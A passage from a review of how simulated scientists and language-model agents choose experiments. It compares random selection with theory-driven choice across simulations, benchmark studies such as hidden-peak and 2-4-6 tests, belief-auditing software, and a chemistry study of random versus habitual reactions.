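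The size of that gap is hard to interpret because Louis and Dubova describe actual error as a percentage error and perceived error as an absolute one. They also measured perceived error on the data the agents had trained on, which makes almost any flexible network look more accurate than it is. Giving the networks more units widened the gap, which suggests overfitting. The model confirms the illusion but doesn't show that random choice removes it, because it has no agents that choose purely at random.

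Louis and Dubova used an optimiser to find the group settings that gave the highest perceived success. Compared with randomly chosen settings, these ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only the 32nd for actual success. A developer who tuned a research agent by how well its theories fit its own data could likewise choose settings that seem successful but perform poorly.

### Four models of the mind

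Musslick and colleagues replaced the Gaussian clouds with four published models of human behaviour, which are closer to real science, and treated each as the truth. Dubova was a co-author, so the study is only partly independent. One model sorts objects into categories and another chooses between gambles. A third performs the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour, and the last switches between two tasks. Each model has three to six variables that an experimenter can set, and returns the probability of a response with a little noise added.

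The theory in every run was a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability. The agent started with ten evenly spaced conditions. In each of the 50 cycles that followed, it chose ten new conditions and refit the formula. The researchers measured the formula's squared error over every permitted condition and repeated each combination of model and strategy 20 times.

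Random choice tied with or beat the four other strategies in 15 of 16 comparisons across four models of behaviour. Novelty tied with it on all four models. Falsification beat it on the gambles and lost on the other three. Model comparison, which looks for conditions where a formula with interaction terms differs most from one without them, lost on all four. Choosing conditions where the formula's prediction was closest to 50 percent tied on three models and lost on one.

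The table shows that the losses varied widely. Model comparison raised the error by more than a third on object sorting and task switching but by only 1 percent on gambles. Falsification won once, reducing the error by about 2 percent. The last column gives the variance of the results from the randomly chosen experiments.

| Model treated as the truth | Error, random | Error, falsification | Error, model comparison | Variance of results under random choice |
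|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object sorting | 0.074 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.034 |
| Gambles | 0.395 | 0.386 | 0.400 | 0.196 |
| Stroop task | 0.231 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.120 |
| Task switching | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.022 |

The last column casts doubt on the whole comparison. An agent that ignored the conditions and always predicted the average result would have a squared error equal to the variance of the results. The fitted formulas had about twice that error on all four models, even with data from randomly chosen experiments. Predictions with the right spread but no relation to the truth would be expected to have an error that large. Either the formulas had learned almost nothing useful, or something went wrong in the fitting or scoring. In both cases, the ranking of strategies is weak evidence about what happens when an agent's theory works.

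The finding about narrow sampling is more reliable because it depends only on the data the agents collected. Experiments chosen by model comparison gave results with 71 to 92 percent less variance than experiments chosen at random, so the agent kept getting nearly the same result. Musslick and colleagues conclude that random choice did well because it captured more varied results. They cite a correlation of 0.51 between variance and final error, but a positive correlation means that more varied data went with larger errors. This is probably because the correlation pools all four models, and the gambles had both the most varied results and the largest errors.

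### A system in which disagreement won

Éltető and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reached the opposite result with ATLAS, which has to infer from a program's choices how the program learns. They tested it on two simple learning programs that repeatedly choose between two options and sometimes receive a reward. The first, a Q-learner, keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. The second, a leaky actor-critic, keeps a preference for each option, which fades over time, and a separate estimate of recent rewards.

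An experiment here is a whole schedule of rewards. It specifies, for every trial, whether each option would pay if the program chose it. ATLAS starts with two random schedules and then repeats a cycle 100 times:

1. It trains 128 neural networks from scratch on all the data so far, with a penalty for complexity that ranges from light to heavy. The penalty closes off connections the network does not need, so what remains can be read as a diagram of how the program works.
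2. It tests each setting of the penalty by training on half of the experiments and predicting the other half. It then draws two networks by lottery, favouring those that predict well but giving every network some chance.
3. It searches for the schedule on which the two networks disagree most. The search starts from a random schedule, flips one reward at a time and keeps each change that increases the disagreement. It does this from 128 different starting points.
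4. It runs the winning schedule on the hidden program and adds the choices to its data.

The measure of disagreement is

disagreement = average over pairs i ≠ j of (ℓ_ii − ℓ_ij)

where ℓ_ij is the average log-probability that network j gives to choices simulated by network i. If the networks are easy to tell apart, each finds its own choices much more likely than the other network does. For example, suppose that on one trial the first network expects the left option 90 percent of the time and the second expects it 50 percent of the time. That trial adds 0.44 to the score. If they expected it 55 and 50 percent of the time, it would add only 0.005, so one trial of the first kind is worth almost 90 of the second.

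Éltető and colleagues compared ATLAS with two random ways of generating reward schedules. One decides every reward by a fair coin flip. The other, common in neuroscience laboratories, varies each option's reward probability in a random walk. They ran ATLAS eight times on each hidden program and each alternative ten times.

After 100 experiments, ATLAS had found the correct diagram in all eight runs for both programs, while coin flips took 1,000 experiments. The drifting schedules also took 1,000 on the Q-learner, and they never found the correct diagram in all eight runs on the actor-critic. ATLAS's networks predicted the hidden programs' behaviour after 100 experiments nearly as well as networks did after 1,000 coin-flip experiments. The networks' inner workings tracked those of the Q-learner as closely after 100 ATLAS experiments as after 500 random ones. The five- to tenfold saving comes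 from these comparisons.

The results of two smaller simulations agree with those of ATLAS. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) simulates an agent that has to discover a hidden rule. After 32 trials, an agent that acted randomly had no evidence favouring the leading rule over the remaining ones, while an agent that sought information about the rules themselves did better. In a small control test of the automated psychologist built by Jagadish and colleagues, experiments designed to separate two theories recovered the true theory better than random experiments did.

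### Whether the theories could hold the truth

One possible explanation for the conflict is that theory-driven choice works when one of the available theories is right. Most of the evidence fits. The networks in ATLAS can represent both hidden programs, and the rule-discovery agent had the true rule on its list. The logistic regressions were too simple for the psychological models, just as a straight line is too simple to fit a parabola. Éltető and colleagues also say that random experiments can do better when the truth is complex or the class of models is restrictive.

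Larger theories alone are not enough, however. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman varied how elaborate their agents' theories could be, and random choice still did best. In Louis and Dubova's model, more elaborate theories fitted noise and made agents more overconfident. ATLAS guards against this by penalizing complexity and testing each kind of network on experiments not used to fit it.

A language model can in principle write almost any theory, but it may be slow to write an unfamiliar one. Jagadish and colleagues had their system study simulated people who followed known strategies. It recovered textbook strategies in five rounds, but took 20 rounds to produce theories that behaved like two unusual ones, in which people relied on a single cue or chose against the majority of cues. So whether the theories such an agent considers include the true one depends partly on how long it searches.

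Agents can also add new theories when a prediction fails. The system in Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) picks experiments for which its current models make different predictions. It then checks its best model against new results and, if the error is too large, asks a language model for more candidate models. This works only if a result reveals the failure, and in the temperature example, choosing experiments where the two bell curves differ would almost never produce such a result.

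Murphy tested the system on chemical rate laws, a kind of ground truth that the Gaussian worlds lack. In one illustration, the system had 15 experiments and seven variables to set. It recovered a law with three interacting effects accurately enough to pass the test, although it added some unnecessary factors. It failed on a simpler law, in which the rate keeps rising as a power of the concentration, because it settled on a curve that levels off. Its typical error on that law was 0.115 on a logarithmic scale, above the 0.05 allowed. Another agent passed on the simpler law but did far worse on the three-effect law.

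### Whether the rival theories differed enough

Disagreement between theories can guide an agent only if they disagree about something that matters. Musslick and colleagues compared two formulas that were identical apart from their interaction terms, so their experiments could only determine how large those terms were. In the Gaussian worlds, the rivals were networks of the same design that exchanged observations or theories.

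ATLAS draws its rival networks from a pool that ranges from far too simple to far too complex, and it retrains them all after every experiment, so old theories don't constrain new ones. Éltető and colleagues tried three ways of drawing the two networks, including one that ignored how well they predicted. The final results did not differ significantly, though the method that ignored prediction was ahead after 50 experiments. The system also did almost as well when they replaced the sparse networks that designed the experiments with ordinary ones of different sizes.

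These tests suggest that exactly how the variety is produced matters little, and that the rivals don't have to be readable theories. They don't show that variety is unnecessary, because every version started from a wide pool. The evidence that variety matters comes more from the simulated communities. Louis and Dubova found that when agents strongly preferred to copy successful colleagues, the agents' predictions became much more alike, and the community's best theories got worse while its worst ones improved.

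### How hard the agents searched for a good experiment

ATLAS searches thousands of schedules before it runs one. The agents in the Gaussian worlds instead picked an old observation and sampled close to it, controlling one property. An agent that chose experiments by disagreement between theories could not go to an unvisited region where two theories differed more. Disagreement therefore did poorly in that study partly because the study tested a weak form of it.

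Better search would probably have helped those agents, but it did not help the ones studied by Musslick and colleagues. Their strategies scored conditions across the whole permitted space and chose the highest-scoring ones, yet model comparison still lost every time. Searching harder helps only if the score is a good guide, and a score calculated from wrong theories may not be.

### How often a random experiment is informative

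Choosing experiments at random does little harm when nearly every experiment is useful. The logistic regression for the object-sorting model had at most 16 parameters to estimate, and the agent had 500 measurements with very little noise. Random conditions were more than sufficient, so choosing them carefully could have helped very little. The Gaussian worlds are similar, because any experiment gives the agent typical examples of what it will be tested on.

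Coin-flip schedules are much less useful to ATLAS. When each reward is a coin flip, a Q-learner's estimates of the two options stay near one half and typically differ by about 0.16. With the settings that Éltető and colleagues used, the Q-learner then picks the higher-rated option about 70 percent of the time, and fast and slow learners behave much the same. If one option always gives a reward and the other never does, the Q-learner eventually chooses the rewarded option more than 99 percent of the time. When the rewards then switch, a slow learner keeps choosing the old option for longer than a fast one, which distinguishes the two.

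ATLAS finds schedules built from such blocks, with a few odd trials that break the pattern. Coin flips would produce a particular 20-trial block, with one option always rewarded and the other never, about once in a trillion tries, so a random agent has to collect its evidence from many weakly informative schedules. This is probably the biggest reason for the tenfold saving, since it also explains why random schedules eventually caught up.

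The random-walk schedules are also random, but a person designed their generator so that one option could stay better for a while. They did nearly as well as ATLAS on some measures for the Q-learner, but for the actor-critic they never revealed the correct diagram, whereas plain coin flips eventually did. Building human knowledge of good experiments into a random generator can therefore improve the experiments or limit what they reveal.

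### What the researchers counted as success

The studies also tested different kinds of knowledge. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, like Musslick and colleagues, scored a theory by its error across the whole space, which penalized agents that ignored part of it. Éltető and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the agent had found the right mechanism. If the mechanism is the same in every schedule, an agent can learn it from a few well-chosen ones without covering the space. They also tested predictions on 1,296 drifting schedules, but these were not drawn by coin flip, so the random data in that study did not especially resemble the test data.

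If the same law holds everywhere, an agent can safely rely on data from one region because what it learns there applies to the rest. In the temperature example, no single law describes the reaction everywhere because the catalyst changes form.

ATLAS differs from the other two main studies in all of these ways, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributes. The missing experiment would keep ATLAS's search and its varied rivals but use networks that cannot represent the hidden program. If ATLAS still beat coin flips, the quality of the search would matter more than that of the theories.

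## Controlled tests of language-model agents that choose their own experiments

The simulated scientists in the previous section followed fixed rules for choosing experiments. A language-model agent has no such rule unless someone imposes one. It reads its results, writes out its reasoning and chooses the settings for its next experiment. Researchers therefore have to learn how it explores by watching it work, usually on invented problems with known answers.

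### A peak hidden in an untested gap

Cang built a test that closely resembles the temperature example. An agent must find the equation that links an output to three inputs. The output rises and then levels off as the first input increases, falls smoothly as the second goes from 0 to 10, and does not depend on the third. Cang then added a narrow peak that covers 7 percent of the second input's range. At its centre, the peak raises the output by about 31 times the measurement noise.

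Each trial began with four random conditions, which Cang redrew until none fell in the peak. In each of the next 12 rounds, the agent proposed up to three new equations and chose two conditions, and a program measured each condition twice and refitted all the equations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol each went through the same 32 trials, with the peak in a different place each time. An agent solved a trial if its final equation predicted new points about as accurately as the noise allowed. The agents knew the input ranges and the noise level but were not told to expect a hidden feature, and they could not run code.

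Sonnet 5.5 measured inside the peak region in 19 of the 32 trials (59 percent), and GPT-6.1-Sol in one (3 percent). Twenty-four uniform random draws would land there at least once in an expected 82 percent of trials (1 − 0.93²⁴). A rule that always measured the midpoint of the widest untested gap reached the region in all 32 trials, and in 30 of them by the sixth round. Sonnet 5.5 solved seven trials and GPT-6.1-Sol solved none. No trial could be solved without the peak, because even the exact smooth part of the equation, used alone, mispredicts new points by about four times the noise.

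Cang applied the gap-filling rule only to the input that carried the peak, which made the peak easier to find. The rule would probably have worked without that advantage. An agent can spread 24 conditions evenly along all three inputs at once by giving each condition a different value of every input. Neighbouring values of the second input would then be about 0.42 apart, and the peak region is 0.7 wide, so at least one condition would land inside it.

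### Why the agents stayed away

Cang's program ranked the equations by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters:

BIC = χ² + k ln N

Here χ² is the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the measurements, in units of the noise, k is the number of adjustable parameters, and N is the number of measurements. Lower scores are better. A peak adds three parameters (height, centre and width), which with 28 measurements raise the score by 3 × ln 28, or about 10. If none of the measurements lies in the peak, the extra parameters hardly reduce χ², and the smooth curve gets the lower score.

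In one trial, Sonnet 5.5 took measurements at the edge of the peak in round 5, where the output was 1.6 noise units above the smooth curve. Two measurements that far off add about 5 to χ² (2 × 1.6²), which is less than the penalty of 10, so the smooth curve still scored better. In round 9 the output was 15.7 noise units above the curve, which adds nearly 500 to χ². The agent proposed a peak in the next round and later recovered the equation.

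The penalty explains why the leading equations had no peak, but the agents could still have found one by chance. Choosing experiments where those equations disagreed most would rarely have helped. Smooth curves fitted to the same data differ most near zero on the second input, where they are steepest, and hardly at all in the middle of the range. Before either agent had measured inside the peak, its top three equations disagreed most at second-input values of 1 or below in 78 percent of Sonnet 5.5's rounds and 64 percent of GPT-6.1-Sol's. They disagreed most inside the peak in at most 2 percent of rounds. Disagreement-based selection worked well in ATLAS, but in this test it would usually have chosen measurements at the wrong end of the range. The disagreements were also small, as GPT-6.1-Sol's top three equations typically differed by at most 0.68 noise units anywhere, which is less than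 the error of a single measurement.

Cang argues that GPT-6.1-Sol did worse because it followed disagreement more closely. The disagreement at the points it chose was typically 92 percent of the largest available, compared with 48 percent for Sonnet 5.5. But neither agent could calculate disagreement, which Cang worked out afterwards. GPT-6.1-Sol made 70 percent of its measurements at just two values, 0 and 2, and a preference for the start of the range would produce the same pattern. It also proposed no new equations in 52 of its 384 rounds. With only two models, Cang can't separate these explanations. There is stronger evidence that both agents explored less widely than random selection would have.

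### What happened after a hit

To study what happened after the agent entered the peak region, Cang ran another 32 trials with Sonnet 5.5. The agent entered the region in 32 of the combined 64 trials and solved 11 of those 32. It succeeded more often when the first signal was stronger. In 19 of the 32 trials, that signal was at least 10 noise units. The agent's leading equation gained a peak in 16 of these 19, and the agent solved nine. In the other 13, the signal was weaker and the agent solved two.

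Sonnet 5.5 also needed to return to the peak after finding it, because a single point cannot determine a height, a centre and a width. It solved all ten trials in which it measured at three or more positions inside the peak, one of the five with two positions, and none of the 17 with one. Returning takes time, and the agent solved nine of the 11 trials in which the strong signal came by round 9 but none of the eight in which it came in rounds 10 to 12.

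These figures probably overstate the effect of the extra measurements, because an agent that has already guessed there is a peak is more likely to measure inside it again. They do show that random draws alone would not have been enough. Twenty-four random draws would put three or more points inside the peak region in only 23 percent of trials. Random draws are a fairly good way to get the first point there, but an agent with a definite idea about the peak can place the next few much better.

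A surprising result is also easier to accept in a synthetic test than in a laboratory, where the agent might attribute it to a contaminated vial. Cang's agents knew the noise level and no measurement went wrong, so a result 10 noise units off the curve meant the curve was wrong.

### A preference for whole numbers

Sonnet 5.5 chose a whole number for the second input in 78 percent of its measurements, and GPT-6.1-Sol in 84 percent. Of the 32 peak regions, 23 contained a whole number and nine lay entirely between two whole numbers. Sonnet 5.5 entered 19 of the 23 and none of the nine. All nine contained a half, such as 4.5, so sweeping through the halves would have found them all.

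Language models round their answers in other tasks too. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examines models' investment advice. Without web search, 89 to 100 percent of the percentages they recommended were multiples of 5, although the instructions did not ask for round figures. Web search reduced the rounding but did not eliminate it.

Asking a model to choose at random doesn't solve the problem. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that when older models were asked for random numbers from 1 to 100, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked 47 and 57 most often, followed by 42 and 73. Turning up the setting that makes a model's output more varied still did not produce random numbers, and some values almost never came up. In the temperature example, an agent that chose only multiples of 10 would never test the hidden band between 102 and 107 °C. An agent with a random reserve should therefore get its draws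 from an ordinary random number generator.

### The 2-4-6 task

Psychologists have studied a similar failure in people since 1960. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. They tried to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and after each one Wason told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

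The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students first thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. These sets also fit the true rule, so each answer was yes and the students grew more confident. Only six of the 29 gave the right rule at their first announcement. For each student, Wason calculated the ratio of sets that conflicted with the ideas the student had written down to sets that agreed with them. It averaged 1.79 for those six and 0.24 for the 22 who first announced a wrong rule. More than half the time, when students had just heard that a rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fit it.

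Wason's task became the standard demonstration of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that the students were using a more sensible approach, a positive test strategy, which means checking cases where the hypothesis predicts a yes. A positive test can refute the hypothesis if the answer can be no, which depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule.

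If the hypothesis is too narrow, every positive test returns a yes, and only a negative test, a case where the hypothesis predicts a no, can expose the error. Wason chose the rule in his 2-4-6 task to create this situation. If the hypothesis is too broad, only a positive test can expose the error. Suppose the true rule is consecutive even numbers and someone believes it is numbers that go up by two. Any set that breaks the believed rule also breaks the true one, so negative tests always agree with the hypothesis, but the positive test 1, 3, 5 refutes it. If the hypothesis and the true rule only partly overlap, either kind of test can expose the error.

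Negative tests can also be very wasteful. Suppose 5 percent of the compounds in a large catalogue dissolve in some solvent. A chemist's hypothesis also predicts that 5 percent will dissolve, but only half of the compounds it picks do. Testing a compound that the hypothesis predicts will dissolve refutes the hypothesis half the time. Testing one that it predicts will not dissolve refutes it only 2.6 percent of the time (2.5/95), because most compounds don't dissolve. Klayman and Ha concluded that positive testing is a good general habit that fails in particular circumstances.

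The temperature example is one of those circumstances. The symmetric curve implies that the yield exceeds 30 percent only between about 46 and 78 °C. The yield also exceeds 30 percent in the hidden band, so the hypothesis is too narrow, and an agent that measures only where the curve predicts a good yield will never discover this. An agent advised to look for refutations would know to test outside 46 to 78 °C, but not where.

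### Language models on Wason's task

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave 11 language models a version of the 2-4-6 task. They wrote new rules, such as all odd numbers or numbers in descending order, and chose starting sets that fit four rules at once, so that a model's first guess would often be wrong. Each model played 80 games, and in each game it alternated 45 times between stating its current guess and proposing a set to test. To classify each test, a second model turned the stated guess into a short program that checked whether the proposed set fit the guess.

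All 11 models mostly proposed numbers that fit their own guess about the rule, and the share of tests that conflicted with it ranged from 12 to 42 percent. With the plain instructions, the models found the rule in 6 to 73 percent of games, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Across models and instructions, success rates tended to be higher when a larger share of tests conflicted with the guess.

That correlation doesn't establish that the habit causes the failures. Some models in the study have an optional mode in which they reason at length before answering. Turning it on in Qwen3-32B raised the model's success rate from 33 to 41 percent, even though the share of conflicting tests fell from about 33 to 12 percent, so the improvement didn't come from running a larger share of conflicting tests.

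Jhaveri and colleagues got better evidence by changing the habit with two remedies that had worked on people. In the first, the instructions tell the model to pick one feature of the last example and test a set with the opposite feature. In the second, sets that fit the rule are called DAX and all others MED, and the model has to find a rule for each. Klayman and Ha had described an earlier human study with the same labels, in which people made even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the task more often because they ran positive tests on both rules.

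For the six models that reasoned before answering, the success rate rose from 42 percent to an average of 56 percent with the two remedies. For the five that answered directly, the average rose from 19 to 25 percent with the first remedy and fell to 13 percent with the second. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on the tests that other models had proposed under the first remedy. An 8-billion-parameter model almost tripled its success rate after training on a larger model's tests, without any special instructions. Models trained this way also did better on a second puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, though not as well as when they got the instructions directly.

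*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) nearly repeated the study with newer models, using categories instead of numbers. For example, a model might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, guess that the rule is "vertebrates", and have to discover that it is "animals". The starting examples always came from a narrower category than the true one, which makes negative tests the better choice. Each of the 12 models played 100 games of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat had the highest success rate, 75 percent, and the best model without extended reasoning reached 41 percent. Models that made a larger share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (a correlation of −0.78).

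Bertolazzi and colleagues then checked, turn by turn, how each guess related to the true rule, as Klayman and Ha's argument requires. For nearly all the models, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns, so positive tests were the wrong choice there. Some models also needed better guesses. In failed games, models more often held guesses that only partly overlapped the true rule, and some fixated on spelling. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter, in 92 percent of the games it lost.

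Both studies selected problems in which the first guess is likely to be too narrow. In research the guess may just as well be too broad, and an agent trained to prefer negative tests could then waste experiments. Random tests favour neither direction, but their chance of refuting a wrong guess depends on the rule. Suppose each test is a random set of three numbers from −99 to 100. If the true rule is increasing order and the guess is "goes up by two", about one set in six fits the rule and almost none fit the guess, so ten sets would refute the guess about 83 percent of the time. If the true rule is three primes and the guess is three primes in descending order, only one set in 512 fits the rule, so ten sets would refute the guess less than 2 percent of the time.

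### Auditing what the agent believes

Telling an agent to test against its hypothesis helps only if the agent then takes the result seriously. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first sorts the failures of a simple agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, on two sets of simulated problems. One, NewtonBench, consists of physical laws altered so that a model cannot recall them from textbooks. In the other, the agent has to find how fast an enzyme reaction runs. The agent failed in four main ways: it made claims that its own data did not support, explored too narrow a range of hypotheses, kept a belief after recognising evidence against it, or had a sound idea and wrote it up wrongly. Unsupported claims were the most common failure on the physics problems, and narrow exploration on the enzyme ones. Keeping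 a belief despite contrary evidence made up about a quarter of the failures on both.

Their remedy, EpiCompass, is software around the agent that keeps a tree of all the agent's hypotheses. After each experiment, the software checks every hypothesis against all the results so far and labels each result as supporting the hypothesis, conflicting with it or irrelevant to it. The language model then divides its confidence among the hypotheses. The tree also records which conflicts a revised hypothesis resolved and which observations it no longer explains, and anything left unresolved becomes a suggestion about where to look next.

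The agent uses these records in two places. When it wants a new hypothesis, it writes four candidates and picks one based on how well the evidence supports it and how new a direction it opens. When it first submits a final answer, it gets the whole tree back and can revise the answer, run more experiments within its budget, or confirm the answer. The language model makes all these judgements, so the audit is not independent of how the model reads its own records.

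Yu and colleagues compared EpiCompass with the simple agent on three language models, under the same experimental limits. The table shows the percentage of laws each recovered.

| Language model | Altered physics, simple agent | Altered physics, EpiCompass | Enzyme reactions, simple agent | Enzyme reactions, EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 79.0 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7 | 53.0 | 87.7 | 90.1 |
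| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 72.1 | 69.1 | 85.2 |

On a third set of problems, about the motion of particles in invented worlds, EpiCompass cut the prediction error with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite from 25.5 to 1.4. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the error fell to a tenth of what it had been without EpiCompass, but the score for the agent's written explanation also fell, from 0.54 to 0.51.

Yu and colleagues also tested a rival method, Popper, which requires the agent to run experiments designed to refute its hypothesis before it submits an answer. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, Popper raised accuracy on the physics problems from 37.7 to 44.2 percent but lowered it on the enzyme problems from 87.7 to 70.4 percent. Trying to refute a hypothesis can use up experiments the agent needed for something else, or lead it to abandon a correct answer.

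Yu and colleagues tested which parts of EpiCompass mattered by removing them one after another, using Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. On the physics problems, accuracy fell from 60.9 to 57.7 percent without the belief updates, to 54.6 percent when they also removed the final check, and to 47.8 percent when they also removed the choice among candidates. On the enzyme problems, removing the belief updates caused most of the loss, lowering accuracy from 79.0 to 67.9 percent, and removing the choice among candidates made no difference. Because the removals were cumulative, the figures don't show what any part would do by itself.

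Over 243 attempts at the physics problems, EpiCompass reduced the share in which the agent clung to a belief against the evidence from 15.7 to 9.5 percent, but reduced the share with too narrow a search only from 16.9 to 14.8 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that pointing out unresolved gaps may not be enough to make an agent's next hypotheses more informative. An audit is also limited to the results the agent already has. It can flag a measurement at 105 °C that conflicts with both curves, but only if the agent took that measurement.

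### Continuing from a dead end

An agent's past work can narrow its search even when it has no theory. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this on agents that look for documents rather than run experiments. They wrote sets of 19 to 29 short documents about fictional worlds and asked questions such as which organisation the curator of an event had founded. In each set, one chain of documents led to the answer and another led nowhere. They started the agent with a record of ten searches along the useless chain, then let it make up to 12 more calls to its search and reading tools. In comparison runs, the ten earlier searches had the same length and form but went through unrelated documents.

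Eight of the nine models tested were less likely to switch to the productive chain after the dead-end record than after the neutral one. For seven of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the drop was between 4 and 17 percentage points, and they still switched in more than 80 percent of trials. Qwen3-Next switched in 87 percent of trials after the neutral record and 23.5 percent after the dead-end one. Whether the instructions described the earlier work as the agent's own or somebody else's made no detectable difference. The content of the record therefore seems to have been enough to reduce switching, without the feeling of responsibility that often makes people stick with a failing plan.

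This is a good argument for taking some choices away from the agent, because random draws don't depend on its record. But the agent still has to interpret the results, and a second test by Xiao and Yu suggests that it may fail at that.

In that test the user mentioned a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by about 42 percentage points for both GPT-5.6 models, mainly because their searches found less of the evidence against it. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found and opened the contrary documents about as often as without the suggestion, but still gave more wrong answers. When Xiao and Yu instructed agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points although it opened hardly any more contrary documents. MiniMax M2.5 opened 7 percentage points more of them but became about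 10 points less accurate. Giving an agent contrary evidence, whether by instruction or by a random draw, does not guarantee that the agent will use it well.

### Random choice against planned choice

Cang compared language models with a calculation of what random draws would do. A few researchers have run the comparison directly, by letting a language model write the hypotheses while a program picks the experiments. Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, did this on noise-free problems from NewtonBench, using the older models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Each run started with a few measurements that varied one input at a time. The program then picked more points from a pool of 2,048, either at random or where the model's hypotheses disagreed most by one of two measures. A fresh copy of the model wrote the final law.

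On the medium-difficulty problems, random selection led to the right law in 37 of 96 runs, and the two disagreement measures in 35 and 36. Each method used about eight to 11 measurements per run. When the model could run code, the numerical error was 39 to 85 percent higher on a logarithmic scale after random selection than with the disagreement measures. On the easy problems with code, however, random selection had the lowest error. The disagreement methods also discarded badly fitting hypotheses before choosing measurements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that choice. The results do suggest that when the law is smooth and free of noise, almost any further measurement is good enough after a few systematic ones.

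Murphy's system, which designs experiments to distinguish between its current models of a chemical reaction, gained far more from planning than Cang's agents did. After 15 observations, its prediction error was about 31 percent of the error with random experiments when it scored models by Cang's criterion, and about 13 percent when it calculated uncertainty more fully. Murphy's program searches numerically for the most informative settings, whereas Cang's agents chose theirs by unaided reasoning. The result is evidence against any general claim that random experiments beat planned ones. It also suggests that an agent with good software could do much better than Cang's did, though not necessarily at finding a hidden peak.

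Stronger agents than Cang's two are also available. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that used Claude Opus 5.5 and chose experiments by expected information gain. On four simulated benchmarks, it was compared mainly with a disagreement-based system. Such a comparison can show which theory-driven rule works better, but not whether either system would find a peak that none of its models contains. Repeating Cang's trials with a stronger model that can run code would test this more directly. Such an agent could compute the widest gap in its data with one line of code, though it might not do so.

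Agents often fail even with good data. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) let agents choose experiments on simulated systems within a budget and write programs to explain the results. The agents received no list of possible terms and were not told which quantities were hidden. They were scored only on how well they predicted new experiments, including some outside the ordinary range of conditions. In 55 percent of the failed investigations, the agent had collected enough data to fill in the coefficients of the true program once Ji and colleagues supplied the rest of it.

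In those cases the agent lacked the right structure, and a random reserve would have helped only if a surprising result had prompted the agent to think of it. In the other 45 percent the data were inadequate, so better experiments, whether random or chosen by the agent, had more room to help. Ji and colleagues also found that, when revising their programs, agents favored changes that reduced error on data they already had over changes that predicted new experiments better.

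## Evidence from laboratories and from agents doing real research

Researchers in a laboratory can't check a theory against the true answer, as they can in a simulation. To compare random experiments with chosen ones, they have to run more experiments and see which method's theory predicts the results better, or compare how much each method cost to reach a known result. Chemists who made such a comparison found that random experiments were better, while the builders of an early laboratory robot found that chosen ones were.

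### Random reactions against chemists' habits

Jia, Lynch and colleagues studied crystals that chemists grow by heating metal compounds in water with an amine, a nitrogen-containing molecule that shapes the crystal (*Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, 2019). A public database held 5,010 of these structures, made with 415 different amines, but 70 of the amines appeared in 79 percent of the structures. Jia and colleagues wanted to know whether those amines were popular because they work better.

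Jia and colleagues chose 55 amines that any laboratory can buy at similar prices, 27 of them popular and 28 rare in the database or missing from it. For each amine they drew about ten reactions at random, varying the acidity and the amount of amine, and ran 548 reactions in all. At least one reaction gave a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines and 21 of the 28 others. The neglected amines did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Having ruled out price, availability and difficulty as explanations, they attribute the popularity to human habit.

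Their own laboratory had similar habits. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions of one type, nearly all at pH 8, the value in the published recipe they started from. The random reactions succeeded over a wide range of pH and more often at higher values.

Jia and colleagues then trained one set of statistical models on the students' reactions, including the failures, and another on the random reactions, using the 37 amines that appeared in both. They tested the best model from each set on 110 new reactions, ten random ones for each of 11 amines that were in neither training set.

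| | Trained on students' reactions | Trained on random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| Share of successful reactions it predicted | 46% | 85% |
| Amines for which it found a working reaction (of 7 possible) | 5 | 7 |

Only 41 of the 110 test reactions succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63 percent of the time. The model trained on three years of students' work did little better.

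However, the test favoured the random data, because Jia and colleagues also drew the test reactions at random, so they resembled the random training set more than the students' set. Random agents had the same advantage in the simulations of Dubova and colleagues. In a second, less one-sided laboratory test, Jia and colleagues ran 100 reactions for which one model predicted success and the other predicted failure. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not. The model trained on students' data was right in 16 of 20 cases, and the model trained on random data in 12 of 20. For six other amines, only the model trained on random data predicted successes that the other did not, and at least one of those predictions was right for each amine. The students' data therefore seem to have produced a cautious model that was often right when it predicted success, while the random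 data produced a model that found successes for more amines.

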